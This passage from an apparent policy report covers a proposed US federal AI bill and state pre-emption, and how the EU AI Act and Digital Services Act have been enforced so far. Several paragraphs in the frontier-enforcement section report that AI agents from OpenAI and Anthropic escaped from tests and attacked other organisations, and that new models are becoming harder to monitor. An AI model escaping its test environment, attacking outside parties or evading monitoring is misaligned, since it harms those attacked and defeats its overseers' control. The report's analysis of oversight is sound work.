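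The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Each violation of such an order could cost $10 million a day. This power would close much of the gap that critics see in the AI Act, because it would apply even to a model that was never sold.

In return, the July version would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. According to Trahan's summary, the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. General laws would remain in force, so families could still bring suits like Garcia's.

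The November elections weakened the case for that bargain among Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress. On 19 November Trahan outlined a rewrite in which the federal law would set a minimum, overriding weaker state rules but leaving more protective ones in force. She would also add disclosure and audits for AI that helps build new models. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month.

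If the federal law were only a floor, someone would have to decide which parts of each state's law protect people better than the federal one. New York has the shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois has the compulsory assessments. Companies might still face several sets of rules, which the industry wants pre-emption to prevent.

The bill will lapse when the old Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, which is short of the 60 Senate votes normally needed to end debate and the two thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Any law will therefore need Republican votes, and probably Trump's signature. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that two of the three speakers at a debate on 1 December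 doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

### Telling borrowing from coincidence

Drafting records could show where the shared rules came from. If early versions of SB 53 contained phrases that appeared in drafts of the Code but in no company's policy, that would be good evidence of borrowing from the EU. Shared rules that companies dislike are better evidence of borrowing than rules they already follow. If American states began to require tests for large-scale manipulation, or adopted a power like the Commission's to designate smaller models, company practice would be a poor explanation for the similarity.

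The authorities' response to later changes would also help show who sets the standard. If several developers weakened their published frameworks next year and the AI Office and California's attorney general both accepted the change, the companies would still be setting it. Objections from both would show that the laws had come to require more than the companies choose to do.

Researchers could learn more from one serious incident than from the statutes about whether the rules have converged in practice. From January 2027, a large American developer that sells in Europe may have to report the same loss of control over a model to authorities in California, New York and the EU. Researchers could then compare what the developer told each authority and when, and check whether any of them made it change the model.

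## How the model has worked inside the EU so far

The case for using the EU's rules as a template assumes that they work in the EU. As of December 2026, it is too early to tell for most of the rules on AI. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, and the Commission has had enforcement powers over frontier developers for only four months. The platform rules have a longer record, but little of it concerns AI.

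### The high-risk duties that did not start

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. Duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, now begin 16 months later, on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices were due to begin on 2 August 2027 and now begin on 2 August 2028.

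The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, but the Parliament didn't vote on the final text until 16 June 2026, less than seven weeks before the August deadline (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). A software company that had paid for testers and lawyers to meet the deadline was worse off than a competitor that had waited.

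The harmonised standards and the national authorities were both late, according to the recitals summarised in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission originally asked for the standards by April 2025. Without them, the maker of the applicant-ranking software has to decide for itself what level of accuracy is "appropriate". In a member state with no authority in place, nobody can check the result.

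The standards were bound to be hard to write. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) compares them with the EU's specification for tests that diagnose diseases such as HIV, which fixes the number of experiments, who performs them, what they measure and the score a test must reach. The Commission's research centre examined eight of the most promising AI standards and rated the maturity and detail of all eight as middling or poor.

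Fundamental rights were a particular problem because, according to Pouget and Zuhdi, the European standards bodies were reluctant to set limits for acceptable risks to rights. The bodies felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority. Some standards organisations suggested that the EU should not use its product safety framework for requirements that need subjective testing. Pouget and Zuhdi wanted the Commission to set such limits itself, for example by deciding that a 20% gap between men's and women's scores in a job assessment calls for further investigation. They predicted the difficulty more than two years before the postponement, so they could not show how much of the delay it caused.

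The delay weakens the claim that product law provides ready-made institutions. The EU's standards bodies, testing organisations and inspectors had decades of experience and still could not prepare for AI in time. Even the rules for AI in lifts and medical devices, where those institutions are strongest, needed another year. A country that copies the method should expect to build much of the AI expertise from scratch, or wait for the European standards and use those.

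The postponement will also have a lasting effect on some products. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if their design later changes significantly. If the maker of the applicant-ranking software launches it in November 2027 and never redesigns it, a private employer could still be using it in 2035 without most of the Act's safeguards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

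Legal 500 points out that the new dates do not depend on when the standards appear. This gives companies a firm date, but if the standards are late again, the EU will have to apply the duties without them, write its own specifications or postpone a second time.

The EU may also change the New Legislative Framework itself. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025) mentions Omnibus IV, a package of proposals that would adjust the framework by aligning the rules on Commission-written specifications across product laws and moving more of the paperwork online. The Commission also announced plans for a broader revision, so a country that copies the framework now may copy a version the EU intends to replace.

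### Four months of frontier enforcement

The chapter on general-purpose models kept to the original Act's timetable. Its duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's account gives 29 August, but Mätzler's firm is more likely to have seen the requests because it represents model providers in the EU.

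Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the more than 30 recipients and mentions several Chinese companies. Providers of models that the AI Act classifies as having systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could matter a great deal, because an employee may know about a dangerous internal test long before the company has to report anything.

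Stan counted 36 people in the evaluation unit, about one for each company that received a request. The AI Office also has other staff, and 36 people are enough to read many letters, but it is much harder to check a developer's claim that its model gives hackers no useful help. The evaluators need access to the model, computing power, and skills for which the developers themselves pay very high salaries.

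Little is known about the answers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that every company had replied and that the AI Office was still analysing the answers, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. She described testing by outside experts as an obligation for very capable models. That goes further than the Act, which leaves the use of outside evaluators to the Code of Practice.

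Three days before that meeting, the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Google had disclosed a similar incident in September (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*), but Virkkunen named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

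The record on incident reporting is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their first incidents before announcing them, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But by November, Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked a full picture. She also said that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing. Reporting deadlines help little in such cases because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

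In November, Virkkunen still described an investigation of the two developers as a possible next step after the requests, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Two October articles, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), had overstated the inquiry's progress by reporting that the EU was already investigating them. By early December, the Commission had not announced any fines, binding orders to change a model or restrictions on a model under this chapter.

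The inquiry has at least shown how the Commission might treat tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official as saying the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Some lawyers believe the Act covers only models already on the market, so the companies might challenge the official's interpretation in court.

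The official's position would let the Commission act after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it would be much less useful for preventing one, because the most important safeguards have to be in place before the test starts. It also fits poorly with the Commission's own guidelines, which apply the safety duties throughout a model's life.

Three non-profit organisations, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others have sent EU leaders an open letter, which Uuk summarises. They ask the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also note that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. The second request is probably more urgent, because the evaluation unit has only 36 people.

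### Platform cases measured in years

The Digital Services Act has a longer record. inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht* reports more than a dozen proceedings since April 2023 and 20 preliminary findings of an infringement. Three companies have had to pay fines totalling €870 million. The online shops AliExpress and Temu were fined €550 million and €200 million, and X was fined €120 million. X's fine concerned its misleading blue ticks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not its chatbot.

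The table compares four cases under the Digital Services Act with the Italian consumer case against DeepSeek.

| Case | Opened | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: blue ticks, advertising and data access | December 2023 | Fine in December 2025; corrective measures accepted in July 2026 | 24 months to the fine, 31 to the measures |
| Meta: reporting illegal content and appeals | April 2024 | Binding commitments in November 2026 | 31 months |
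| TikTok: Romanian election | December 2024 | Still open in October 2026 | At least 22 months |
| X: Grok's sexualised images | January 2026 | Undecided in early December 2026 | At least 10 months |
| DeepSeek: warnings about false answers (Italian consumer law) | June 2025 | Binding commitments in December 2025 | 6 months |

The Commission answers critics who call it hesitant by saying that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines. The Meta case gives this reply some support, since Meta agreed without being fined to make illegal content easier to report. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that users previously needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the reporting tool and will now need no more than two. The Commission also accepted X's plan to correct its infringements after fining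 the company, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

Such delays would matter more for frontier AI. If a developer releases a new model every four months, a case that lasts 24 months spans six models, and the one the Commission first examined may no longer be in use when it decides. An order to fix that model would then be useless, though an order about how the company tests its models could still help. The Commission may move faster under the AI Act, which has its own procedure, but it has not yet completed a case under the Act.

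Grok is the closest thing to a test of how the platform rules apply to generative AI. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could use the chatbot to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that it produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. X already had to assess such risks, but according to Vergnolle, none of its three risk reports assessed Grok.

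The Commission asked about this kind of risk almost two years before the scandal. In March 2024 it requested internal documents from eight large services, including X, on how they were handling the risks of generative AI, including gender-based violence and harm to minors, according to Fast Company's *Europe—worried about AI risks like deepfakes and hallucinations—still has questions*. The requests did not prevent the scandal. This is a bad sign for the AI Office, whose enforcement has so far consisted mainly of similar requests.

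The ban on AI that makes such images took effect while the Commission was still deciding whether X had broken the older law. The provider of a general image generator can also break the ban if such images are a foreseeable result that users can easily reproduce and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Companies must obey the ban before they have final guidance. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

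Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of the ones it has. The Grok case gives some support to both. The ban gives victims and authorities a much simpler argument than one about the quality of a risk assessment. But the Commission could have acted under the existing rules before the scandal if it had noticed that Grok was missing from X's reports.

Consumer law produced the quickest result in the table but also the most modest, since DeepSeek mainly promised clearer warnings. The new Product Liability Directive is too recent to have a track record.

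### Too many duties in some places, too few in others

Graux and colleagues examined the AI Act alongside other EU digital laws for the European Parliament's industry committee. They found that each law was reasonable by itself, but that companies often face duplicate or unclear requirements because several laws apply at once.

When a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, data protection law often requires it to assess the risks to people's data. From December 2027 the AI Act will also require it to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The two assessments differ in scope and procedure and fall under different supervisors, but they cover many of the same facts. Graux and colleagues recommend that authorities recognise each other's assessments. The AI Office has since drafted a template for the fundamental rights assessment and is asking for comments until 15 January 2027.

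Other duplications affect frontier developers more directly. A company with a very large search engine may have to assess systemic risks under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which use the term differently. It could also have to report an attack on its servers under both the AI Act and the EU's cybersecurity law. Graux and colleagues think such burdens fall hardest on small European firms, since large foreign companies can absorb the cost. They finished their study in September 2025, before most of these duties had applied in practice, so they could identify where duties might overlap or conflict but could not measure how much companies pay to comply.

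The DMA High Level Group gives an example of tension between legal duties. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to share some data so that smaller rivals can compete, while data protection law requires companies to process as little personal data as possible. The group also lists five EU laws that restrict manipulative design, including in AI interfaces, and warns that differing interpretations by authorities could lead to both over-enforcement and under-enforcement. It proposes only that regulators keep exploring ways to cooperate.

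According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the July amendments remove some of this duplication by putting the AI Office in sole charge of many systems, though national authorities still supervise the exceptions.

The EU's record also has gaps. Grok was missing from X's risk reports although the platform rules already applied to X, and the Commission says it will not apply the AI Act's rules during tests. Another layer of rules would not necessarily close either gap, because closing the first required someone to read the reports and object, and the second comes from how the Commission interprets the Act.

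Graux and colleagues are also concerned that the AI Office is part of the Commission and has no legal personality or protected budget of its own. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, so a decision to fine an American developer could become part of a wider bargain. A country that copies the model could avoid this by making its regulator independent.

### A retreat, or an ordinary correction

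Critics can read this record as a retreat. The EU dropped its main deadline for high-risk AI six days before it arrived, and some products will never have to meet the duties. It also weakened a duty that already applied. Companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but under the law's new wording they explicitly need not guarantee any particular level of it.

Supporters see the changes to the AI Act as the normal correction of a new law. Before proposing them, the European Commission consulted the public, companies and a panel of small businesses about problems with the Act. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* stresses that companies have more time but the core requirements are the same. The duties for frontier models began on time, and legislators also added two bans and gave the AI Office powers to inspect companies and impose repeated penalties until they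 comply.

The first reading fits the high-risk rules better, because it is hard to call the delay routine when the institutions that caused it were supposed to be the method's main advantage. The second is more convincing for frontier AI, because the EU neither delayed nor weakened the duties on frontier models. For a country interested mainly in those models, the postponement is therefore weaker evidence against the template than critics suggest. But keeping to the timetable is also weak evidence for the template, since a law can take effect on time without changing anything.

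If the standards are ready and the high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027, the delay will look like an ordinary correction. A second postponement would be strong evidence of a retreat, as would starting the duties when most national authorities have too few staff to enforce them.

The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic should provide evidence on frontier models sooner. If the AI Office tests a model itself, finds something its developer missed and gets it fixed, the chapter will have achieved something that voluntary policies did not. A court ruling on whether the Act covers tests would matter almost as much. If the inquiry ends with only an exchange of letters and the Commission keeps learning about incidents from newspapers, other countries will have little reason to copy this part of the EU's approach, even though it was never postponed.
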